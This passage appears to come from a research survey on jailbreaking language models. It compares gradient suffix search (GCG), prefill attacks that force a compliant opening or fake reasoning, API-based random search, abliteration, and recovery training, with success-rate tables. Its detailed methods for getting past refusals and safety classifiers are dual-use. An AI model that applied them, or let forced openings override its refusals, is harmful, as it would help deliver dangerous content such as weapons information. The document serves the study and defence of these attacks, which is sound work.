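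Stronger search algorithms succeed much more often. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new algorithms, starting from more than 30 existing ones. One test targeted gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe for other systems. The attack had to make the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful message as safe. The best existing algorithm succeeded on 48% of requests and the best new one on 80%. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best success rate rose from 82% to 100%.

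So the low figure for gpt-oss-20b may reflect the weakness of the search more than the model's resistance, a problem Carlini and colleagues warned about in 2023. Still, the agents' algorithms only had to produce a short fixed output, a label in one case and a single word in the other, while a jailbreak must also get a full answer after the opening.

### When the model writes the opening but not the answer

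A low loss guarantees only that the model is likely to write the target opening. The model can still refuse, stop or write something useless after it. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG with the standard target opening on four open models and labelled 800 replies by hand. They separated outright refusals from incomplete replies, which stop after the opening, and unfaithful replies, which go off topic or give unrealistic instructions.

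The table below shows the results for 20-token suffixes under a stricter automatic judge. The last column gives the success rate after the researchers replaced the standard opening with one they selected for the model and request.

| Model | Full answer | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Full answer with selected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 24.0% |
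| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% | 42.0% |

Llama 2 usually refused and Gemma 2 almost never did, but Gemma 2 gave a full answer no more often than Llama 2. In the hand-labelled replies, a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, so the failure rate hardly changed. Prefilling the standard opening had a similar effect. The standard opening was therefore a weak target for these models, whether the model or the attacker wrote it.

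The standard opening was also hard to elicit. Llama 3, for example, rarely begins a reply with the opening's first word, and a version that matched its usual style gave lower losses and higher success rates. Zhu and colleagues automated the choice of openings. They collected candidates from models whose refusal training others had removed, then scored each one on how often the target model gave a full answer when prefilled with it, estimated from 25 replies, and on how likely the opening was before any search. These measures often conflict because longer openings lead to full answers more often but are harder to elicit.

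The search can also aim for several openings at once by minimising

−log [p(t⁽¹⁾ | x) + p(t⁽²⁾ | x) + …]

where each t is an acceptable opening. If a model gives two openings a probability of 0.3 each, this counts as 0.6, although neither is likely enough on its own.

The gains were larger when GCG could write the whole message instead of having to keep the original request. In this setting, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 79.5% on Llama 3 and from 7.4% to 51.2% on Gemma 2. The researchers used the same judge to choose openings and to score the final attacks, which could favour their method, but success rates also improved under three other judges. They suspect that developers had trained newer models to recover from the standard opening, and that this training did not carry over to other openings.

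The final attack changes only the user's message, but the attacker designs it using prefills on an open model. Being able to prefill one model can therefore help an attacker target another that they can't prefill, provided the finished message also works on that model.

### Where in the message the tokens go

In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, ARCA did much better on LLaMA when its tokens came after the question. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested whether GCG's success also depends on token position. They used 100 AdvBench requests on five open models from 2023 and 2024, and ran one search with the tokens before the request and another with the tokens after it, both inside the user's message.

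Whether the tokens worked better before or after the request varied by model. Placing them before it succeeded more often on Qwen2.5 (60% to 45%), and placing them after it did on Mistral (94% to 71%). On the other three models, the success rates differed by eight percentage points or less.

A failed attack sometimes worked when the attacker moved the finished tokens to the other side of the request. On Vicuna, tokens made to go before the request worked 83% of the time in that position and 99% of the time if the attacker tried both positions. For suffixes copied from Llama 2 to Vicuna, trying both raised the success rate from 24% to 73%. Part of any such gain comes from having two tries. Changing the position helped little with the hardest transfers between models, and tokens copied from the other four models worked on Llama 2 at most 1% of the time.

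The experiment also complicates the explanation that suffixes work by capturing the model's attention. With tokens placed before the request, most layers still attended more to the request than to the added tokens, even when the attack succeeded.

### Computing costs and odd-looking text

A GCG search takes a lot of computation. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) put the computation needed to fit one suffix to two models at 513,000 model evaluations, and described such attacks as needing 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, a search for one task took about 1.5 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor, and a search over 18 tasks took 21.9 hours.

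Some methods need less computation. Hofer and colleagues found that random swaps did about as well as swaps chosen by gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) builds suffixes one token at a time from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It reports 89% success on Vicuna after a minute per request, compared with 70% for a gradient method that took over an hour. However, it counts a request as jailbroken if any of five replies contains no refusal phrase. In Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison, which used a trained classifier and different requests, the same method scored 12.2% on Vicuna. Computing time and the need for gradients are not much of an obstacle to attacking a small open model, but to attack a closed one, the attacker still needs a surrogate that resembles it.

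GCG suffixes also look like gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. Jain and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a prompt of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The filter blocks prompts that score above a threshold, set just high enough to let every plain AdvBench request through. It caught at least 99% of prompts with GCG suffixes on each of five models. A second version, which checked the prompt in blocks of ten tokens, caught all of them.

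An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss, so that the search also favours natural-looking text. Jain and colleagues found it hard to achieve both aims with GCG. Their best compromise, a ten-token suffix, jailbroke the model 52% of the time and got past the block-by-block filter 32% of the time. Suffixes built from likely words, like those of Sadasivan and colleagues, should be harder to catch.

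The filters also flagged 6 to 9% of ordinary instructions. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to block outright and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks. A perplexity filter would find little to detect in disguised requests written in normal prose.

Jain and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who has the weights may not need a suffix, because retraining the model can remove its refusals.

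## The view that attackers can write the opening of the reply

Researchers who take this view think Carlini and colleagues' limit on the attacker applies only to particular products. Attackers who run a model themselves or use an API that accepts prefills can write a compliant opening straight into the reply, so they don't need to search for a suffix. Attackers who have the weights may not need to retrain the model either.

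Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the attack by the point at which the model starts to choose its own words. The attacker fixes the first k tokens of the reply, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model draws the next one from

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

where x is the prompt and the dot stands for any token in the vocabulary. The request inside x does not change. In Carlini and colleagues' notation, the reply is Gen(P_pre ‖ X ‖ P_post ‖ ŷ), so the model reads the attacker's text last.

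In the earlier bread example, a suffix made the target opening appear in almost half of replies. A prefill guarantees that opening, although the model may still refuse or write something useless afterwards.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, translated a model's internal states into vocabulary words as it read a forced opening, and measured how strongly these pointed to refusal and to harm. Both signals weakened as the opening got longer. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to about the level found with harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level. A model can therefore continue a harmful reply while its internal states still indicate that the request is harmful.

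### Forced openings on Llama 2 and Vicuna

Six months after Carlini and colleagues' study, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) argued for this threat model in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They considered the same restriction in the GCG paper unnecessary for open models, though they accepted it for attacks copied to closed ones. They called unrestricted input "an increasingly practical assumption" because companies such as Meta had publicly backed open models. Their attacker only needs to be able to get the model's next-token prediction after any text.

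The researchers compared two kinds of opening. The plain one agreed to the request and restated it, like the target openings in AdvBench. The extended one added the first few words of an answer and stopped mid-sentence. For a bread recipe, it might agree to help and break off after "Mix". They expected a model to have difficulty refusing when it was already in the middle of a sentence that complied with the request.

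A helper model with no safety training wrote the extended openings using 15 examples. With only five or ten, it sometimes wrote much of the answer itself, which would have left the target model little to do. The researchers tested the attack on 485 AdvBench requests. They used the Llama Guard model to classify the replies as safe or unsafe, and one researcher also judged the replies from the smaller Llama 2 model.

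| Opening | Llama 2 7B, automatic judge | Llama 2 7B, human judge | Llama 2 13B, automatic judge | Vicuna 7B, automatic judge | Vicuna 13B, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain | about 20% | 35.3% | 22.9% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Extended | 66.2% | 90.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

The extra words made a large difference on Llama 2 and almost none on Vicuna, which usually complied after the plain opening. In 31% of the cases with an extended opening on Llama 2 7B, the automatic judge rated a reply harmless that the human judge had marked as harmful. Vega and colleagues suspected that the automatic judge gave too much weight to apologies and refusal phrases. The human judge counted a reply as harmful even if the model changed course later, because an attacker would already have the harmful part.

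The helper model took about one second per request to write openings in batches and eight seconds to write them one at a time. The researchers estimated that a person could write one in under a minute, while optimisation methods such as GCG could take one to two hours per request. Sadasivan and colleagues' faster search, published the following year, narrowed that gap on Vicuna, but a prefill still needs neither gradients nor repeated runs of the target model.

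Vega and colleagues conceded that a service is safe from this attack if it builds the template on its own server and places everything the user types in the user's message. A company can host an open model this way as well as a closed one. They thought ChatGPT and OpenAI's chat API probably worked like this and left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their threat model. They therefore agreed with Carlini and colleagues about what someone on a chat website could do. They also conceded that a harmful reply was much easier to get than a high-quality one. Some of the replies they counted as successes were very general or possibly wrong.

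### What commercial APIs let an attacker see and write

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) applied the same reasoning to closed models by adapting each attack to the model's API. OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of likely tokens but did not offer prefilling, while Anthropic's accepted prefills but did not return probabilities.

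Where they could see probabilities, the researchers used random search. They put the request in a hand-written jailbreak prompt, which told the model how to begin its reply and which phrases of refusal to avoid, and added a suffix of 25 tokens. Each round then had three steps:

1. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
2. Run the model and read the log-probability of an agreeable first word.
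3. Keep the change if that probability rose, and undo it if it did not.

The search ran for up to 10,000 rounds, with up to ten restarts. Unlike GCG, it needs no gradients and scores only one token of the reply. OpenAI's API reported only the 20 most likely tokens, but the hand-written prompt usually got the desired word onto that list. A bigger problem was that the same prompt returned different probabilities on different runs, even at temperature zero, so it was not always clear whether a change had helped.

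Starting from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request made the search faster and more successful. On Llama 2 7B, the hand-written prompt alone had a success rate of 0%. Random search raised it to 50%, and a better starting suffix raised it to 100%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the prompt alone succeeded on 28% of requests and the full method on 96%. These figures cover 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

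Random search does not write any part of the reply, so it is still an attack on the input. It depends on the model's token probabilities, which a chat website does not show. A provider can stop reporting these probabilities or change how it reports them. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models used a setting that let callers shift the probabilities of chosen tokens. The attacks stopped working after OpenAI changed the setting so that it no longer affected the reported probabilities.

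Andriushchenko and colleagues had no access to Claude's probabilities to guide a search, so they tried a suffix found on GPT-4 and, separately, a prefill that agreed to the request and restated it. Both headline attacks also used the hand-written prompt and allowed repeated tries, so neither shows the effect of the suffix or the prefill alone, but the researchers also reported results for the parts separately.

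| Model | Prompt and copied suffix, 100 tries | Prompt alone, 1 try | Prefill alone, 1 try | Prefill alone, 10 tries | Prompt and prefill, 1 try | Prompt and prefill, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 54% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 2% | 34% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 64% | 96% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 48% | 36% | 66% | 100% | 100% |

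Claude 3 Opus provides the clearest evidence for the view. The copied suffix failed on every request in 100 tries, while the prefill alone worked on 64% in a single try. If each try had a 64% chance of working on every request, ten tries would have worked on practically all of them. They worked on 96%, so two of the 50 requests were probably much harder than the rest. The comparison does not show that Opus could resist a suffix made for it, because nobody outside Anthropic could run the search on that model.

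On Claude 3 Sonnet, attackers could do just as well through the input, since the suffix attack and the prefill attack both had a 100% success rate. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single try with the prompt alone succeeded more often than a single try with the prefill alone, and the two together succeeded on every request. Writing the opening therefore accounted for most of the attack's success on some models, while on others it worked best combined with an attack on the input.

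GPT-4, which judged the replies, probably inflated some of the scores. The prefill attack on Claude 2.1 reached 100% after 100 tries, but GPT-4 gave full marks to some replies that copied the prompt's outline of an answer without filling it in. On Claude 3 Haiku, ten tries with the prefill alone scored 98% with GPT-4 as the judge and 32% with a check for refusal phrases.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic has since stopped accepting prefills on newer versions of Claude, but later researchers have continued to use prefills where they are available. Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 whether models notice inserted text. They supplied prefills to Claude models through Anthropic's own software and to Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models through a service that resells access to many providers.

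### Prefills on open-weight models since 2025

Struppek and colleagues criticize most earlier studies of prefills for covering few models and few ways of writing an opening. These studies include one by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, which tested three small or older models, and one by Li and colleagues, which used a language model to refine the prefills. The study by Struppek and colleagues covers 50 open-weight models from six providers and 23 prefill strategies. The strategies include simply agreeing to the request, claiming that the user and the model have already discussed it, adopting the role of an expert, and starting a computer program that will contain the answer.

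For most strategies, a version of Gemma 3 with its refusals removed wrote five variants of the prefill for each request. Across all strategies, there were 115 prefills per request. The requests were the 179 in ClearHarm, which mainly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two models judged every reply without seeing the prefill. A reply counted as a success only if one judge scored its helpfulness at four or more out of five and the other classed it as harmful.

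For the baseline, the researchers sent each plain request 115 times, to match the number of prefills, and divided the replies into 23 groups of five, one for each strategy. They could then compare the best strategy with the best group of plain requests, and all 115 prefills with all 115 plain requests.

| Model | Plain request, best group of 5 | Best prefill strategy, 5 variants | Plain request, 115 tries | All 115 prefills |
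|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 update | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

For Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1, much of the success with 115 prefills came from repetition, because these models usually answered at least once when researchers sent the plain request 115 times. Repetition cannot explain the results for Kimi K2 Thinking or Qwen3-Next Instruct, which almost always refused the plain request, however often it was sent, but almost always complied with at least one prefill.

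For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best strategy succeeded on at least 87% of requests with either judge alone, but on only 32.4% when both judges had to agree on the same reply. The lower figure is a cautious estimate, so the model may be less resistant than 32.4% suggests.

Larger models were no safer in general. In one Qwen family, attack success with all 115 prefills rose with size, from 69.8% on the smallest model to 84.4% on the largest.

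The attack's success rate depends heavily on how the attacker words the opening. Averaged over six recent models, a general agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and an agreement that named the request succeeded on 47.1%. For the bread recipe, the first would promise to help, and the second would promise to help bake bread. The best strategy, at 73.7%, imitated a system message that approved the request. A made-up scholarly citation and a line announcing step-by-step instructions each reached about 67%. Strategies that reversed words or broke up sentences did badly. A test that uses only a general agreement would therefore greatly underestimate how often an attacker who controls the opening can succeed.

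Yang and colleagues report high success rates on two small, newer models from a single reply to a single forced opening. On Gemma 4 E4B, the forced opening succeeded on 80.5 to 89.0% of requests in three sets, compared with 0 to 5.0% without it. On Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning turned off, it succeeded on 64.2 to 79.0%, compared with 0 to 1.3% without it. With a forced opening of 500 tokens, success rose to between 83.0% and 94.0% across the two models, although an opening that long may already contain part of the harmful answer.

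### Forced text in a model's reasoning

On reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues mainly placed their prefills at the start of the reasoning rather than the visible answer. In successful attacks on the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, the reasoning typically contained organised instructions or computer code, often followed by a refusal in the visible answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is reasonable if the attacker runs the model and can read all its output. But a service that hides the reasoning might show its user only the refusal.

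They also tried skipping the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it and then forcing the opening of the visible answer. This sometimes worked better. On Qwen3-14B, the best strategy succeeded 55.3% of the time when the forced text was in the reasoning and 89.4% when it was in the answer. On the large DeepSeek-R1 model, moving the forced text to the answer lowered the success rate from 96.1% to 66.5%. Newer Qwen models mostly still produced reasoning after the inserted marker.

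The position of the prefill mattered most on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. When the researchers forced text into the reasoning, the 115 prefills together succeeded on 25% of requests to gpt-oss-120b. The model usually explained briefly why it could not help and then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and forced the opening of the visible answer, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of requests to both gpt-oss models.

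Removing the model's reasoning caused part of this increase. With no forced opening, 115 plain requests to gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 0.6% of ClearHarm when the model could reason and on 29.6% when its reasoning was empty. The prefills accounted for the rest of the rise to 100%. This suggests that the model's reasoning was important to its defence, and that whoever writes the template can remove that reasoning.

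Leaving the reasoning stage empty also makes the model less capable. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2%, but with this change almost every prefill strategy lowered the score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The loss might matter more to an attacker who needs help with a difficult technical problem than to one who wants facts the model can recall. ClearHarm's requests need little reasoning, so the high success rates on them do not show how useful the attack would be for harder tasks.

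Struppek and colleagues found a way to keep most of this ability. They noticed that gpt-oss-120b usually starts by assessing whether a request is safe, so they wrote a prefill that imitated the assessment but concluded that the request was acceptable. This succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points. Harmful replies averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies with empty reasoning. A similar prefill for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8% of requests, or 83.8% if the researchers ended the reasoning right after it. The low success of general prefills on these two models is therefore poor evidence that they can resist an attacker who has studied how they normally reply.

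*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a different attack, in which the user asks a harmless question and the attacker plants a harmful question and a short jailbreak prompt in the model's reasoning. The smallest model in each family resisted best, partly because it was the most likely to ignore the planted text and answer the original question.

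### Reasoning models reached through an API

Most of this evidence comes from models that the researchers ran themselves. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), however, in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested three models through their providers' APIs, which at the time accepted some form of prefill. They describe the forced text as a payload and the API feature as one way to deliver it. Their attacker has no access to weights or gradients and needs only ordinary developer access and knowledge of the message format.

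The researchers sent 100 AdvBench requests to each model under six conditions. One opening was a general agreement that stopped mid-sentence, and the other named the request. They used each with and without several steps of forced reasoning, which an older model without safeguards had written for that request. DeepSeek's API has a separate field for reasoning. Gemini and Claude lacked one, so the researchers imitated a reasoning section inside the reply.

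| Forced text | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| General opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Request-specific opening | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning and general opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Reasoning and request-specific opening | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Forced reasoning had almost no effect on its own but made both openings more effective on Gemini and DeepSeek. Brůna and colleagues attribute this to where the forced text ended. The reasoning ended with a complete sentence, so the model could still start a refusal, but the openings stopped mid-sentence, where a refusal is a much less natural continuation.

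This may also help to reconcile the result with the high success rates that Struppek and colleagues found for text forced into the reasoning. Their prefills began a chain of reasoning for the model to continue, and the researchers counted harmful content in it. Vega and colleagues also stopped their extended openings mid-sentence. Brůna and colleagues instead supplied a finished plan with a closing sentence intended to discourage further reasoning. None of the three studies changed only the ending of the forced text, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

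Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever complied, even though its API accepted the prefill. In its worst condition, another 8% of replies contained more than a sentence of harmful material before the model stopped. By comparison, a single prefill succeeded 64% of the time on Claude 3 Opus in 2024, although the two studies used different requests, judges and sizes of model. The Haiku result shows that an attacker who can write the opening does not always succeed. The test cannot separate the effect of Claude's training from that of any safeguards around the model. Gemini's optional safety filters, by contrast, were off by default.

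The automatic judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, so it also judged its own replies. One of the researchers checked 100 of these by hand and agreed with it on 92. Most of the disagreements were by one grade on a three-point scale.

### Models with their refusals removed

Jain and colleagues' point about suffixes is also an objection to studying prefills on open models. If anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, it may not matter much that they can also write the opening of its reply. A common method called abliteration edits the weights to suppress the refusal direction in the model's internal state, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse, without a jailbreak. People have already published abliterated versions of many open models, which an attacker can download.

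Struppek and colleagues compared prefills against abliterated versions of three models. Each abliterated model had five tries at every ClearHarm request, without a prefill. The researchers concluded that the abliterated model's success rate roughly matched that of all the prefill strategies combined, but the combined strategies had 115 tries. The best single strategy, with five variants per request, is a fairer comparison.

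| Model | Abliterated, 5 tries | Best general prefill strategy, 5 variants | All 115 general prefills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, empty reasoning for prefills | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100% |

With five tries each, abliteration did better on all three models, and by a wide margin on Qwen3-Next Thinking. The tailored prefill with shortened reasoning narrowly beat abliteration on that model, with 83.8%, but someone had to study the model's usual replies to write the prefill.

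The researchers also compared the quality of successful replies by having GPT-5.2 pick the clearer, deeper and more complete of the two methods' best replies to each request. The prefilled reply won 86.9% of comparisons on gpt-oss-120b. On the Qwen models, the abliterated model's reply won 85.8% for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. The tailored prefill raised prefilling's share of wins on Thinking from 7.8% to 28.5%. The general prefills again had an advantage, since the researchers could choose from up to 115 replies per request instead of five. Abliteration can also damage a model's general abilities, which may partly explain the result on gpt-oss-120b.

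The objection is therefore mostly right about people who run models themselves. Prefills give them a quick alternative to editing the weights, and sometimes a better answer, but little that they could not get by other means. The objection is much weaker for hosted models, because a hosting company's customers normally cannot edit the weights but can write the opening of the reply if the company's API accepts prefills.

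## The view that models should withstand a forced opening whoever the attacker is

Some researchers force the opening of a reply mainly to find out how a model's refusals work. If a model refuses a harmful request but answers it after a few forced words, its training has probably made harmful answers hard to start without making them hard to continue. On this view, the result matters even if the model accepts no prefills, because other attacks may exploit the same weakness.

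The main source for this view is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). They call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and deep if the model can still refuse after a harmful start. They consider prefill attacks a practical risk, but they argue more broadly that shallow safety training is the common weakness behind several attacks, most of which involve no prefill.

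### Forcing a refusal on a model without safety training

Qi and colleagues tested aligned models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The models usually began their refusals with the same few words. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then forced the base versions of both models, which have had no alignment training, to start their replies with a refusal. The table shows how often the replies were harmful.

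| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any forced opening, the aligned versions gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Forcing the base models to begin with the five words "I apologize, but I cannot" therefore made them look almost as safe as the aligned ones. This is probably because people who write those words rarely go on to give full instructions, so a base model has already learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues. Safety training could exploit this by making the first words of a refusal likely without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

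### Measuring how far the aligned model differs from the base model

To find out whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how much the aligned and base models disagreed at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the aligned model's distribution over the next token v and q is the base model's, then

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

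where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the aligned model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens in the forbidden bread recipe example. At the start of the reply, the base model gives a refusal a probability of 0.2 and the recipe 0.8, while the aligned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is 1.54, using natural logarithms. If the reply already contains "Mix the flour and", the base model gives "water" a probability of 0.9 and the aligned model gives it 0.88, so the divergence is only 0.002. The aligned model is very unlikely to start the recipe, but would continue it almost exactly as the base model does.

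The researchers measured the divergence on harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one for each HEx-PHI request. They computed it at every token, given the request and the answer up to that point. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

This pattern alone does not prove that the training was shallow. Later tokens are often easier to predict from the text before them, so two models may agree on them for reasons unrelated to safety. Forcing the opening tests more directly whether the training was shallow, because it measures what the model does.

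Qi and colleagues forced the first k tokens of each harmful answer on the aligned models and let them write the rest. The attack success rate on Llama 2 7B was 42.1% with five forced tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the protection was lost within five tokens, and the rate with 40 was not far below the base model's 68.6% on plain requests.

### Why training might stop at the first few tokens

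The probability of a harmful answer h splits into two factors, one for its first token and one for the rest:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, so the model never gives the answer by itself but always gives it if someone supplies one token.

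They suggest that standard training methods do little to lower the second factor. In instruction tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, who don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises replies the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

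*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters in small steps. Under the paper's assumptions, the updates mainly affect early tokens and leave the probabilities of later tokens close to those in the base model. The theorem covers instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The experiment with forced refusals suggests why this could happen in practice. If a base model already continues a refusal correctly, training has little to correct after the first few words.

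### Suffixes, repeated sampling and retraining

If safety depends on the first few tokens of a reply, any method that changes those tokens should work as an attack. A suffix search such as GCG changes them through the user's message. In repeated sampling, the attacker varies settings such as the temperature until one reply happens to start without a refusal, and the model then continues it. Repeated sampling succeeded on 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests on Llama 2 7B.

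Retraining a model changes how its answers open. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. At the start of training, the model's errors were largest on the first few tokens of these answers, so those tokens produced the largest updates. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The researchers then tested whether protecting those tokens would preserve the refusals. They multiplied the usual training update for the token at position t by a weight

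wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ)

σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Δₜ is the log-probability of the training token under the original aligned model minus its log-probability under the model being retrained. The two models start out identical, so Δₜ is 0 and the weight is 1, as in ordinary training. As the token becomes more likely under the retrained model, Δₜ turns negative and the weight shrinks towards zero. A larger βₜ makes it shrink sooner. The paper sets βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

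With this restriction, training on the harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after a full run of ordinary training. On Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The restriction also helped when the training data was harmless. Ordinary training to summarise conversations raised Llama 2's attack success rate to 23.4%, but with the restriction the rate was 3.2% and the summaries were almost as good. The largest drop in performance was in mathematics, where Llama 2 scored 37.4% after restricted training on school-level problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training.

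Protecting mainly the first five positions preserved most refusals, which supports the claim that refusals depend on the first few tokens. The restriction is a useful defence for a company that retrains models on its customers' data, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without it.

### Training models to refuse after a harmful start

The obvious remedy is to train the model on the situation that normal training leaves out. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which the reply starts with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. In the bread example, the reply might stop after "Mix the flour" and continue with an apology. They left out the harmful part in half of the training draws and made it between 1 and 100 tokens long in the rest. To preserve ordinary behaviour, they also trained the model on its own earlier replies to harmless instructions.

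Researchers often call this deep alignment, but "recovery training" describes the method without implying that it works. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 7B.

| Attack | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
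| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The retrained model's ordinary replies beat an older OpenAI model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining. Later training on harmless data was less likely to remove its refusals, though training on harmful data still could.

This test used the same forced openings as the test on the original model, and all of them were shorter than the longest harmful passages in the training data. The results therefore do not show what happens when an attacker forces a longer opening.

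### Longer forced openings

*Any-Depth Alignment* tests models with forced openings taken from the answers of a GPT model deliberately trained to misbehave. Those answers average more than 3,500 tokens. With 500 forced tokens, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in each of four sets, while a version with recovery training refused 47.0% to 61.3%. The paper concludes that recovery training "merely pushes the failure point deeper".

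Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that the paper describes as strongly aligned, refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after 100 forced tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never complied in a later test by Brůna and colleagues, but their forced openings were much shorter. The Sonnet 4 test counted a refusal only if certain phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that changed the subject or refused later would have counted as failing.

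In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested recovery training and found a large difference between models. After the training, a short forced opening succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on at most 1.0% of requests in each of three sets, but a 500-token opening succeeded on 56.0 to 66.0%. Against Qwen3.5-4B, a 500-token opening succeeded on 4.0 to 18.2%, compared with 83.0 to 91.7% without the training. Recovery training can therefore generalise to much longer openings, but not reliably.

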